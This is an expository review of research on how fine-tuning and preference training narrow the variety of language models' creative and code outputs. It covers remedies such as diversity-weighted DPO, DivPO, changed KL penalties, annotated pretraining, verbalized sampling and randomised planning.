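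To test the idea without relying on a judge, the researchers wrote 108 programming tasks that specify only the input, such as a list of groups of four numbers. The model can write any program that takes this input. A program is good enough if it runs on every test input and returns something, and two programs differ if they return different results. This measures variety in what programs do, unlike the comparisons of contest solutions, where every program must do the same thing. For creative writing, the researchers used 100 story prompts from Reddit and had GPT-4.1-mini rate the stories' quality and similarity. They tested base, SFT, DPO and RL versions from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families.

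Preference-trained models, especially those trained with RL, often scored lower on diversity measures that ignored quality. On measures that accounted for quality, they scored higher than both the base and the SFT models, for programs and for stories. However, Shypula and colleagues found that the preference-trained models' working programs were less varied than those of the other models. The preference-trained models scored higher overall because many more of their programs worked.

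The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Karouzos and colleagues also found that correct answers became more alike, and that part of the total loss of diversity came from having fewer errors. The dispute is over how to weigh a narrower range against a higher success rate, and the scoring rules affect the result. The pairwise score for code treats a working program and a broken one as completely different. Five copies of one working program and five broken programs would therefore score 0.56 out of 1, despite including only one distinct working program.

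The score for a pair of stories is the product of their two quality ratings and their dissimilarity. Two stories each rated 0.4 for quality, with a dissimilarity of 0.8, score 0.13. Two stories each rated 0.8, with a dissimilarity of 0.3, score 0.19. A model can therefore improve its score while its stories become much more alike, as long as they also become much better. This is a reasonable way to rate a tool, but it combines diversity with quality instead of measuring diversity alone.

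The appropriate measure depends on how people use the model. For a writer who wants fifty ideas from a fixed number of attempts, it is the number of good, different results, as Shypula and colleagues propose. If fifty people each want one story, they will discard failures and retry until they get something acceptable, so the variety among their final stories depends only on the variety among good outputs. Preference training did worse on this second measure, at least for programs.

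### Settings that suit a base model

In these studies, diversity falls most between the base model and the first checkpoint after it, but this is also the least fair comparison. Thennal and Hatzel found the Olmo 3 base model's stories incoherent, so some of its 6.9 effective stories per prompt may just be incoherent in different ways. An instruction meant to help a base model also changes what it writes, as the *New Yorker* results show.

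The shared temperature of 0.6 causes a similar difficulty because it is low for the base model. When Karouzos and colleagues reran the base model at its recommended settings, the average distance between its outputs rose from 0.32 to 0.37, and the effective number of stories rose from 6.9 to 7.9. The low temperature had therefore made the base model look less diverse than it is, so the reported losses are, if anything, too small. They did not rerun the finished versions, whose output might also become more varied at a higher temperature.

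Li and colleagues instead used a temperature of 1.2 throughout. A base model's probabilities are less concentrated than a tuned model's, so at this setting it samples unlikely tokens more often, which can make its text incoherent. This may partly explain the base model's very high style variance and short continuations.

Comparisons among the later checkpoints avoid most of these problems because they all accept the same instructions in the same format. In the smaller model's stories, DPO reduced the mean distance left after SFT by 15% on the reasoning route and 18% on the direct route. In the larger model, it more than halved the variance in style between continuations of the same opening. Preference optimisation narrowed creative writing in both cases, as the sharpening formula predicts. The larger loss at SFT is probably also real, given how far the story scores fell, but its exact size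 depends on how the researchers treated the base model.

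## Fine-tuning experiments that try to change or restore diversity

Researchers can separate the effects of the data from those of the training method by training copies of the same model and varying only one factor. Such experiments show that homogenisation persists after ordinary fine-tuning and often gets worse. Training on more varied answers, or changing what training rewards, can restore much of the measured variety, though researchers have mostly tried this on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

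### One metaphor among a thousand examples

Fortier and colleagues argue that a model learns its most common answers in pretraining and that SFT only brings them out. They first measured the similarity among 50 answers to each of 100 chat prompts, using two sizes each of Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, a family built on Llama 3.1. After SFT, the average similarity was already between 0.71 and 0.81. Preference training with DPO then raised it by about 0.03 for the Olmo models and 0.09 for the Tulu models. The researchers conclude that the answers have converged before preference training. This fits the Olmo results, but the Tulu models' scores after SFT (0.71 and 0.73) are close to the 0.7 that Schaeffer and colleagues found typical of different ideas given in response to the same prompt.

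The main experiment controlled the tuning data. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general instructions with answers, none of which involved metaphors, and 30 metaphors that taught the format "[topic] is a [image]". The 30 metaphors left out the five topics they planned to test and any image likely to be used for them. The researchers then prompted the tuned model for 100 metaphors on each topic. It mostly compared time to a river and nostalgia to a photograph, although the tuning data contained neither comparison.

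Next, they added a single metaphor for each topic and trained the model again. When the added metaphor used the image that was already most common, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of outputs, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12%. Metaphors about food, which the model had never produced for these topics, had no visible effect of their own. The table shows the most common image in each condition.

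| Topic | Untuned model, assistant-style opening | Tuned on the format only | Food image added | Tuned with the food image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | river | sandwich | river, 48% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | photograph | cupcake | photograph, 46% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow | sushi | shadow, 20% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | map | potluck | map, 34% |
| Hope | light, 33% | compass | ice cream | window, 13% |

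The food metaphors slightly reduced the leading image's share, from 39% to 32% averaged over the five topics. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 reduced it more, from 39% to 28%.

Fortier and colleagues go too far in concluding that tuning data can reveal and amplify convergence but cannot introduce it. In their own follow-up, the model learned to use the sandwich metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times, although even seven copies are less than 1% of the tuning examples. The name Elara is further evidence against their conclusion, since it became a common name in Olmo 3's stories despite hardly occurring in its pretraining text.

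A simple calculation shows how one copy could have little effect and seven a large one. Suppose that each copy multiplies the odds of its image by the same factor. In a check that adjusted all the model's weights, one river metaphor raised the river's share from 57% to 90%, multiplying its odds by about 7. At that rate, one copy would raise an image from 1% to about 7%. An image that started at one in 100,000 would still be too rare after one copy to turn up in 100 samples, but five copies would bring it to 14% and seven to 89%. Real training is unlikely to be this regular, and one copy had a smaller effect for the other four topics. Still, the calculation suggests that pretraining makes familiar images more likely at the start but doesn't prevent tuning from establishing new ones.

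### Favourites in an untuned model

The first column of results in the table comes from a test with no tuning. The researchers gave the base model the words "Here is a metaphor about time: Time is" and let it continue. It compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same words, it compared time to a river in 87% of outputs. With the same opening, the base versions of Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of outputs, respectively.

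Putting three well-known metaphors before the request worked almost as well. Llama named a river in 82% of outputs and a thief in 17%. With three less conventional metaphors, the share naming a river fell to 27%, and 71% of outputs used one of 26 other images. So the favourite images do not depend on phrases that sound like a chatbot. We would expect these results if homogenisation partly reflects the prompt.

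For three of the five topics, the tuned model's favourite differed from that of the untuned model given an assistant-style opening. This makes it less clear that tuning reveals a favourite the model already had. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model has several competing associations, and that prompts and tuning data determine which one appears in its output.

The study covers five topics, all abstract nouns with well-worn metaphors, and the researchers fine-tuned only one model. They did not trace the favourites to the pretraining corpus, beyond a preliminary finding that frequency in the corpus does not by itself predict them. The claim that pretraining taught the model these preferences is therefore an inference from what the tuning data left out. Claude also wrote the added metaphors, so even the 30 format examples may have passed on some of an assistant's preferences.

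### Changing the whole tuning set

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tested how the variety of the tuning data affects a model's output. From a collection of synthetic short stories labelled by topic and persona, they built training sets of about 200,000 stories each, with topics spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 values, and fine-tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model on each set. The variety of topics in the model's own stories rose and fell with the variety in the training set. The same happened with sets that contained 8, 12 or 23 personas. This agrees with Karouzos and colleagues' observation that Olmo 3 lost the most diversity at SFT when only two other models had written the answers.

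Both results can be true because the experiments changed very different amounts of data. Fortier and colleagues changed about one example in a thousand, which adjusts probabilities that pretraining has already set, so familiar images remain more likely. Springer and colleagues changed the whole set, and training on 200,000 stories confined to five topics can override what the model learned before. The studies also measured different outcomes, the most common answer in the metaphor study and the number of remaining topics in the story study. Pretraining may largely determine which answers are most common, and tuning data how far they displace the rest.

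The size of the tuning set probably matters too. Springer and colleagues found that diversity fell as they added tuning examples, and that models that fitted the tuning data more closely were less diverse. Pretraining therefore has an unusually large influence when the tuning set has only about 1,000 examples, as in the metaphor study. Fortier and colleagues suggest that more varied tuning data might not directly solve the problem, but they did not test broad changes to the data, and the story experiment suggests that such changes do help.

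### Giving unusual answers more weight

Ordinary preference training takes no account of how common a good answer is. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, changed DPO so that rare good answers count for more. They define an answer's deviation as its average embedding distance from the other answers to the same prompt. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the quantity that training reduces is

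−δ_w · ln σ(β ln [π(y_w)/π_SFT(y_w)] − β ln [π(y_l)/π_SFT(y_l)])

Here π is the model in training, π_SFT is the model after SFT, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Setting δ_w to 1 gives ordinary DPO. In the new version, δ_w is the preferred answer's deviation, shifted and rescaled so that the lowest value for a prompt is 0 and the average is 1. For example, deviations of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 become weights of 0, 0, 1 and 3. Pairs in which one of the two most typical answers is preferred then have no effect on training, and pairs in which the most unusual answer is preferred count three times as much as in ordinary DPO.

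The researchers trained two base models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on about 421,000 stories from Reddit, using upvotes as the measure of quality. They generated four stories for each of 1,000 new prompts. The best model's stories were nearly as varied in meaning as the human ones and slightly less varied in style. A separate model trained on the upvotes rated their quality slightly below that of GPT-4o's stories. It also rated the human stories below those of the commercial assistants, so its scores may reflect polish more than anything a human reader would value.

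Much of the gain came from the data. Even the models trained on the Reddit stories with ordinary SFT or DPO produced more varied stories than the commercial assistants, including GPT-4o when it was prompted to write stories unlike its earlier ones. The new weighting added a smaller gain. The size of that gain is uncertain because the researchers measured diversity with the same embedding models they used to compute the weights, and training tends to improve scores on whatever measure it uses.

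To check the results, five of the paper's authors compared sets of four story summaries without knowing which model had written them. They found the new model's stories more diverse than GPT-4o's in every comparison, and more often thought its set contained the best story (68% to 24%). They judged it more diverse than the ordinary DPO model in 62% of comparisons and less diverse in 26%, but agreed with each other only slightly better than chance on this question. The difference in quality between these two models was not statistically significant.

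Some of the added diversity may come from stories that drift away from the prompt. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt was "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." GPT-4o's four stories were about a manager, two new kings and an heir, all of whom doubted themselves. The new model wrote about a troubled president, a couple sheltering from a storm, a family that hunts marine spirits and a young bear prince. These stories are more varied, but two of them have no obvious king, even a metaphorical one.

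The method also needs many answers to each prompt. When each prompt had at most four, quality fell, probably because many preferred answers received a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 or choosing better stories restored the quality but lost part of the gain in diversity. Few tuning datasets contain many human answers to one prompt, and such answers are expensive to collect.

### Choosing rare good answers over common poor ones

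Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, use the model's own answers instead of human ones. For each prompt, the model generates a pool of answers and a separate reward model scores them. Their method, DivPO, pairs the rarest answer among those near the top of the range of scores with the most common answer among those near the bottom, whereas ordinary DPO would pair the best answer with the worst. Training then proceeds as in DPO.

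In DivPO, the setting ρ determines how close to the top score an answer must be to be eligible as the preferred one. At 0, the method is the same as DPO. At 0.3, answers in the top 30% of the score range are eligible. At 0.5, every answer is in either the group eligible to be preferred or the group eligible to be rejected, so a mediocre but rare answer can become the preferred one. The simplest measure of rarity is a low probability under the model itself, so DivPO directly counteracts typicality bias.

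The researchers tested DivPO on 10,000 requests for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. Llama 3.1 8B gave the name Astrid more than 10% of the time, and on average 24% of its valid values were distinct. DPO with fresh answers at each step reduced this share to 9%, while the best version of DivPO raised it to 54%. The reward model's scores hardly changed. The abstract's "45.6% more diverse" is the percentage-point difference between DivPO and DPO, and DivPO's share of distinct values was about six times DPO's.

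The abstract also reports a 74.6% increase in story diversity over DPO, with a 6.4% loss in quality. Both figures come from a task in which the model listed five keywords for a story with a given title but did not write the story. When the original Llama assistant, without the extra training, turned the keywords into paragraphs, the stories were also more varied than with DPO, at about the same quality. Higher values of ρ increased diversity further but slightly reduced quality.

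The results for general requests show the trade-off most clearly. The win rate in the table is against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 and adjusted for length. Diversity is the number of different words in 32 answers to a prompt.

| Training | Different words | Win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 1,393 | 23.6% | 2,643 |
| DPO | 995 | 41.3% | 1,915 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.3 | 1,327 | 41.7% | 1,985 |
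| DivPO, ρ = 0.4 | 1,455 | 42.3% | 2,138 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.5 | 1,910 | 31.3% | 3,878 |

At a ρ of 0.3 or 0.4, DivPO kept the quality that DPO had added and avoided most or all of the loss in vocabulary. At 0.1 and 0.2, it also kept the quality but avoided slightly less than half of the loss. At 0.5, quality fell sharply. Longer answers contain more distinct words, which explains part of the vocabulary figure for 0.5, but at 0.3 the answers were only 4% longer than with DPO and used 33% more distinct words. These figures measure vocabulary, however, and are only weak evidence about the variety of ideas.

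When Chung and colleagues compared the two approaches on their Reddit stories, weighting by deviation gave more diversity and DivPO often gave slightly higher quality scores. Neither study looked at deeper narrative patterns. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, examined these patterns and found that stories still converged on the same emotional arcs and types of opening after training designed to preserve diversity. Matthews and Hamilton likewise judge that new post-training techniques have had little impact so far.

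### Changing the penalty in the objective

Another group of methods changes the penalty that keeps a model close to its reference version. The usual penalty is KL(π ‖ π_ref), or reverse KL, which averages over the trained model's answers, so answers the model has stopped giving have little effect on it. Forward KL, or KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's answers instead, so dropping one of them leads to a large penalty. In the earlier example with plots A, B and C at 50%, 30% and 20%, a model that always returns plot A has a reverse KL of only 0.69 but an infinite forward KL.

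With forward KL as the penalty, the best possible model has the form

π*(y|x) = β · π_ref(y|x) / (λ − r(x, y))

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that plot C has a reward 0.1 higher than the others and β is 0.001. With reverse KL, the other two plots practically disappear, at about one in 10⁴³. With forward KL, A keeps 0.5% and B keeps 0.3%. The output is still highly concentrated, but a thousand stories would include about eight with one of the other plots.

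*Beyond Reverse KL* extends DPO to forward KL and other measures of divergence. According to Lanchantin and colleagues, reverse KL gave the best accuracy and the worst diversity in the paper's experiments, while forward KL gave the best diversity and lower accuracy. The formula suggests this trade-off, because forward KL makes the model keep some probability on all the reference model's answers, including the bad ones.

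Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, also blame the usual KL penalty, which they argue makes models overweight majority opinions. Reverse KL consists of two parts: a reward for entropy, which favours variety, and a penalty for text that the reference model finds unlikely. Their method gives each part its own weight. If γ is the weight on entropy and β the weight on the other part, the optimum becomes

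π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/γ) · exp(r(x, y)/γ)

Making γ larger than β gives a power below 1, which flattens the reference distribution and can offset the sharpening caused by typicality bias. With γ at twice β and equal rewards, the three plots would move from 50%, 30% and 20% to about 42%, 32% and 26%. But flattening makes all rare texts more likely, whether original or broken, so the reward has to distinguish between them.

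Researchers have applied the same idea to SFT. Ziniu Li and colleagues (2024) proposed a version that adds an entropy term to the usual cross-entropy loss, which discourages the model from putting nearly all its probability on the answers in the tuning data. Springer and colleagues point out that such methods do not distinguish which features of a distribution are worth keeping. A model can increase entropy by varying its word choice without producing new plots.

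Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, target meaning more directly by rewarding a group of answers jointly for quality and semantic diversity. They use a determinantal point process, which scores a set by the determinant of its table of similarities. For two answers with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². It is 0 if the answers are identical, so a second copy of a good answer adds nothing. It is 0.36 at a similarity of 0.8 and 0.91 at 0.3.

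### Choosing a subject before writing

Springer and colleagues try to make fine-tuning change how a model writes without changing what it writes about. For pretraining, another model labels each passage with short tags, such as its topic, location, action and characters, and the new model learns to produce the tags followed by the passage. During SFT, the researchers place tags between each prompt and its answer but exclude them from the training signal, so the model learns how to answer without learning which subjects are common in the tuning data. Given a prompt, the finished model first writes a set of tags and then an answer that fits them.

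They pretrained three small models this way and compared them with standard models trained on the same number of tokens. Each model wrote stories beginning with "Once upon a time", and a judge model labelled eight features of every story, including its genre and setting. The table shows the average entropy of the labels (higher means more variety).

| Parameters | Base model | Standard SFT | SFT with annotations | Share of the loss avoided |
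|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The paper's headline figure of about 85% is for the largest model. Average accuracy on nine reasoning and knowledge tests was 62.3% with annotations and 62.4% without, and school mathematics scores were also within about a point of each other. The writing is less convincing. One sample story with annotations includes the line "the cities grew strange, and humans became less relatable to one another". Models this small write weak prose with or without annotations, so the experiment does not show how the method would affect the quality of a model that writes well.

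The main practical drawback is that developers must annotate the pretraining data. When the researchers applied only the tuning step to a 1-billion-parameter model with standard pretraining, its diversity was 7.06, which closed less than half of the gap between standard SFT and the full method. The tags must also be present when the model writes. Without them, the largest model's score fell from 8.30 to 7.01.

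The same study compared official base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Stories became more varied with model size in the base versions but less varied in the tuned ones. Asking for ideas first or for several stories at once narrowed the gap but did not close it. The researchers suggest that larger tuned models write less varied stories because they fit the narrow tuning data more closely, which agrees with their finding about closeness of fit.

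This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the trend comes mainly from released models, whose developers may have tuned different sizes differently. In the table above, where every size was tuned with the same procedure, diversity after standard SFT stayed roughly level across sizes. Those models cover a much narrower range of sizes, so the results do not rule out the trend. Either way, using a larger model is unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

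In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) take a less demanding approach, fine-tuning an existing model to insert markers that open passages written more like a base model's. They report narrative diversity that matches or exceeds that of systems combining several models, with no loss of quality. People rated the results more creative than the ordinary post-trained model's in 70.3% of cases, though these ratings are better evidence about single texts than about variety across a set.

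### Training on human literature

One remedy for an assistant's default style is to train it on good human writing. The Reddit experiment by Chung and colleagues is the closest test of how this affects variety across a set of outputs. After SFT on many people's stories, the models wrote more varied stories than commercial assistants did, but less varied ones than the human writers, and they received the lowest quality scores in the comparison. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) applies a similar idea earlier in training, by continuing the pretraining of a base model on creative writing chosen for its range of styles and narratives before applying reinforcement learning.

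Choosing text with high surprise for the model may also help. *Learning by Surprise* (Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues, 2026) measures surprise by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average −ln q over a document's tokens, where q is the probability the model gave each token. If every token had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4. In experiments with four models and three collections of text, the researchers repeatedly had the models continue human-written openings and then fine-tuned them on the results.

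Models degenerated fastest when fine-tuned on the least surprising documents, assigning more and more probability to a few tokens. Selecting the most surprising documents from a mixture of human and machine text reduced the damage about as much as using only human text, and sometimes more. This selection did not require knowing which documents were written by humans.

Matthews and Hamilton list this work, which they describe as fine-tuning on high-entropy text, among remedies for homogenisation. But the experiment concerns model collapse, so it shows how to lose less variety over repeated rounds of training, not how to make a finished assistant more varied. Gambetta and colleagues note that repeated fine-tuning on the same human documents can also cause effects similar to collapse. And perplexity does not measure literary merit, since a misprint raises it as much as a good metaphor does.

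Fine-tuning on a single author's work has produced the most striking results. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI systems with writers trained in creative-writing degree programmes. Both wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Twenty-eight readers with the same kind of training and 516 other college-educated readers judged the excerpts without knowing which were AI-generated.

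*When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it* (University of Michigan, 2026) reports that experts preferred human writing when AI systems had only instructions to work from, although many general readers preferred the AI's. After the systems were fine-tuned on an author's books, even the experts often preferred the AI's excerpts for both style and quality. Fine-tuning also removed many of the typical features of AI prose, such as a high density of clichés, and detection software rarely identified the results as AI-written.

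Fine-tuning can therefore remove the assistant's usual manner. But the readers compared one excerpt with another, and a single excerpt cannot show whether the model repeats itself. A model tuned on one novelist could write fifty excellent openings that all share that novelist's favourite setting and turns of phrase. If its users all wanted stories, their stories would still share a style, though a different one from before. Fifty models tuned on fifty authors would probably be more varied as a group, since each would repeat different habits.

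Researchers could measure this by giving each tuned model the same prompt fifty times and comparing its stories with a set from the original assistant. The author's own books would give a rough idea of how much variety to expect, though they weren't all written from the same prompt.

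## Prompting and sampling for more varied output

Unlike fine-tuning, prompting and sampling methods leave the model unchanged and alter only the request or the way a program draws tokens from the model's probabilities. They need few resources and also help to diagnose the problem. If a new prompt restores variety, the model could still produce it but did not do so with the ordinary request. This conclusion needs a further check, because a prompt can introduce variety that the model would never have produced alone. A failed prompt is weaker evidence, because a different one might have worked.

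### Drawing less likely tokens

The sharpening formula suggests what a higher temperature could achieve. If typicality bias has raised the reference distribution to a power of 3, sampling whole texts at a temperature of 3 would apply a power of 1/3 and give

π_ref(y|x) · exp(r_true(x, y)/3β)

The higher temperature restores the original distribution, but it also cuts the weight of the reward for real quality in the exponent to a third. Real samplers also apply temperature to each token separately. If an unsuitable token has a 0.1% chance of appearing at each position, a 1,000-token story will contain one on average, or ten if the chance rises to 1%.

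Thennal and Hatzel sampled stories from three post-trained versions of the small Olmo 3 model, using five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 and four values of top-p. Top-p had no consistent effect. Temperature clearly affected only the version whose only post-training was SFT. When that version wrote the reference story and one of the two candidates, its own candidate won 99.2% of the time at a temperature of 0.2 and 76.9% at 1.0. Results for the versions with preference training hardly changed, as one would expect if that training had left most of the probability on a few tokens. They did not test temperatures above 1.0, where the effect might have been larger.

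Min-p sampling is meant to make high temperatures usable by discarding every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. Suppose the fraction is 0.1 and the candidates for a name are Elias at 0.6, Mara at 0.3 and Tom at 0.1. The cut-off is 0.06, so all three stay. If Elias had a probability of 0.95, the cut-off would be 0.095 and only Elias would remain. The method therefore keeps more tokens when the model has several plausible options than when it has one.

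When Jiang and colleagues tried min-p on their chat prompts (fraction 0.1, temperature 2.0), 61.2% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8, although fewer exceeded 0.9. Schaeffer and colleagues object that min-p may not increase diversity, in which case its failure is not evidence about other methods. They cite a reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's developers, who had left out a third of the scores. The full set showed no advantage for min-p over ordinary sampling in quality, diversity or the balance between them.

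The original figures complicate this objection. If the 61.2% is a share of answer sets, like the 79% for the default settings, the min-p run did reduce repetition. But that run also doubled the temperature, so the reduction may not be due to min-p.

### Asking for something different

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested five rewordings of the plain request for a metaphor, using each with their 15 models on all 12 topics. The first added the word "creative". The second asked for an original metaphor without clichés, and the third asked for inspiration from an unexpected field. The fourth told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and the fifth told it to think of the metaphor most models would produce and then choose another approach. The researchers fixed all five in advance.

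The comparison used three embedding measures, each computed at three levels (within models, between models and for all answers pooled). Every rewording produced more varied answers than the plain request in at least 79.6% of the 108 combinations of topic, measure and level. The poet prompt did best, raising the effective rank (an estimate of how many independent directions the embeddings spread in) from 17.4 to 28.9 within models and from 43.7 to 120.2 in the pool. It also produced the shortest answers, so longer answers do not explain the gain.

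The gain in ideas was much smaller. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to about 4, a difference that chance could easily produce. The labelling model also failed to classify 39% to 45% of the new answers, up from 20%, and some of these may have been original and others just obscure. The study did not measure quality. It supports the claim that a simple instruction can make a model's most common idea less frequent, but most of the rise in effective rank could come from new wording.

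Thennal and Hatzel tried a stronger instruction, with more discouraging results. They had models take turns writing stories for the same prompt. They showed each model all the earlier stories, including those by other models, and told it to write one as different as possible. Stories by the same model became less alike, but in most cases they still resembled each other more than they resembled other models' stories. Model stories as a group also remained much closer to each other than to human ones.

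This result concerns rankings, so it does not rule out a rise in variety. Two model stories could move far apart and still be closer to each other than either is to a human story. The automatic judge in this test was also the weakest of the study's three, agreeing with human annotators 77% of the time. Still, even with every earlier story in context, the models did not reach the human range. A model told to differ from a list of stories may change the setting and characters but keep a conventional plot.

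### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling as a remedy for typicality bias. The user asks the model for a set of answers instead of one. A typical prompt is "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities. Tell me a joke about coffee." The model writes five jokes in a single reply and states a probability after each. The user keeps all five, or a program picks one at random, either with equal chances or in proportion to the stated probabilities. To collect 30 jokes, the program sends the request six times. The user can also ask for less typical jokes by requesting only those with a probability below a threshold such as 0.01.

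Asking for several jokes at once should produce more variety than asking for one joke several times, because each kind of request has its own most likely reply. A request for one joke tends to return the model's most likely joke, and in the paper's example five separate requests produced the same joke about coffee getting mugged. The most likely reply to a request for five jokes is a list, and lists in existing text rarely repeat one item five times, so even a model that strongly favours one joke should return several different ones. The probabilities the model states beside the jokes are text it generates, not measurements of its internal probabilities.

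The researchers tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each and 30 answers per prompt. The table gives the diversity score, which is 100 times the mean embedding distance, and people's ratings of how different pairs of answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task and measure | One answer per request | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
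| Poems, diversity score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, diversity score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, diversity score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalized sampling multiplied the diversity score by 1.6 to 2.1. A plain list, which asks for several answers without probabilities, achieved 59% to 89% of that gain. Much of the benefit therefore comes from generating each answer with the earlier ones in context. Human ratings showed the same pattern for jokes, but for stories, people saw almost no benefit from a plain list and a modest one from adding probabilities. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. The basic version of verbalized sampling lowered quality somewhat, especially in small models, while a version that asked the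 model to reason first raised diversity and, in large models, quality.

Later comparisons cast doubt on whether asking for probabilities helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, verbalized sampling scored higher for coverage with a Llama model (93.8% against 92.4%) but lower with GPT-4o (87.2% against 92.8%). Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, also found that plain lists often did better than verbalized sampling. They suggest their result differed because they tuned the length of the lists and collected up to 512 answers per prompt. Asking for a list is well supported, but asking for probabilities helps in some tests and not in others.

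In the dialogue test, one model tried to persuade another, which was playing a person, to donate to a children's charity. At each turn, the model playing the person wrote several possible replies, and a program chose one. Zhang and colleagues compared the simulated conversations with 200 real ones. Verbalized sampling brought the spread of donations closer to the human pattern, and some simulated people resisted or changed their minds. GPT-4.1 with this method matched a small Llama model fine-tuned on real conversations. The replies were more varied than with ordinary prompting and nearly as varied as people's, but their language was more complex.

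### Leaving the choice to dice

A model that can list options may still be bad at choosing among them at random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes a model that chose the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the target distribution. Geng and colleagues avoid this weakness by making the choice outside the model. For a story, the model first names a series of decisions, such as the setting, the main character and the point of view. It then lists options for the first decision, and a random number generator picks one with equal probability. This repeats for each remaining decision, with the model listing options that take the earlier choices into account. The model then writes a story that fits all the choices.

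Five decisions with six options each allow 7,776 plans, although the model never has to list more than six options at once. Earlier choices also lead to options that a general list might omit, such as a senate conspiracy in a story set in ancient Rome.

On chat prompts, 256 answers from Claude Opus 4.8 using this method had 7.1 times the Vendi score of 256 ordinary answers. About 55 answers from this method were as varied as 256 from plain lists. The researchers counted only answers whose quality was above 95% of the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt, so nonsense should not have inflated the scores. When asked for a horror story about a Singapore apartment, the model wrote some stories in the second person, which it did with none of the other methods.

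The gains persisted when the model always took its most likely token, which removes randomness from the model itself. They were also larger in more capable models, even where ordinary answers became less varied. This is strong evidence that post-trained models still have many alternatives available, but it does not show that their own probabilities have become less concentrated. Giving each option an equal chance also makes an odd option as common as a natural one, so the stories may not match the proportions that human writers would produce.

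### Supplying different authors

Users can also add variety by giving the model different information each time. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, Wilkens (2026) had GPT-5 write 1,400 opening chapters of literary novels. Each prompt included one of 233 invented author biographies, which GPT-5 had modelled on real writers nominated for major prizes. One describes a writer born in Portsmouth in 1950 and raised abroad in a military family. The comparison chapters came from a prompt that only asked for the first chapter of a literary novel.

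The average similarity between chapters was 0.682 with the bare instruction and 0.580 with the biographies. It also fell for science fiction, from 0.665 to 0.601, and for mysteries, from 0.657 to 0.610. But the longer prompts also included instructions to act as an expert novelist, be original, and write a plan and character descriptions before the chapter. Wilkens did not test these parts separately, so the biographies may account for only some of the fall.

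There is indirect evidence that the biographies account for much of the variety. Chapters written from the same biography had an average similarity of 0.71, higher than with the bare instruction, even though those prompts also included the expert role, the plan and the request for originality. The variety appeared when the biography changed. Telling the model to write as if in a particular year between 2005 and 2016 made no difference, so it matters what information the prompt adds.

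GPT-5's chapters look more varied than the 258 prize-listed human novels, which had an average similarity of 0.635, but the comparison is uneven. Wilkens represented each long novel by the average of its parts, which can smooth out differences that a single chapter would keep. The human novels also came from one prestigious part of the market, while the instruction to be formally innovative may have pushed the model towards unusual forms. The fall from 0.682 to 0.580 is more informative because the same model wrote both sets of chapters, although those from the bare instruction were generally shorter.

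### Programs written one after another

For code, Jangra and Muresan compared temperature, verbalized sampling and iterative generation, in which the model sees its earlier programs and has to write a different one. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 added about 1 to the Vendi score of the correct programs, and raising it further to 1.2 added about 0.5. Weaker models produced fewer correct programs at high temperatures. Verbalized sampling added between 0.38 and 4.13, depending on the model, and iterative generation added between 0.98 and 6.22.

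Iterative generation with Gemma-4-31b gave the best result, reaching 70.5% of the human score at equal sample sizes. The comparison covered 412 problems with at least 25 correct programs from both the model and people. The model could solve these problems repeatedly, so the figure may be lower for harder ones.

Both prompting strategies also helped this model include the benchmark's two human approaches in a set of ten programs. The table groups the results by how the two human programs differed.

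| Difference between the human programs | Ordinary sampling | Verbalized sampling | Iterative generation | Both approaches named | Ten other human programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General approach | 28% | 50% | 61% | 47% | 70% |
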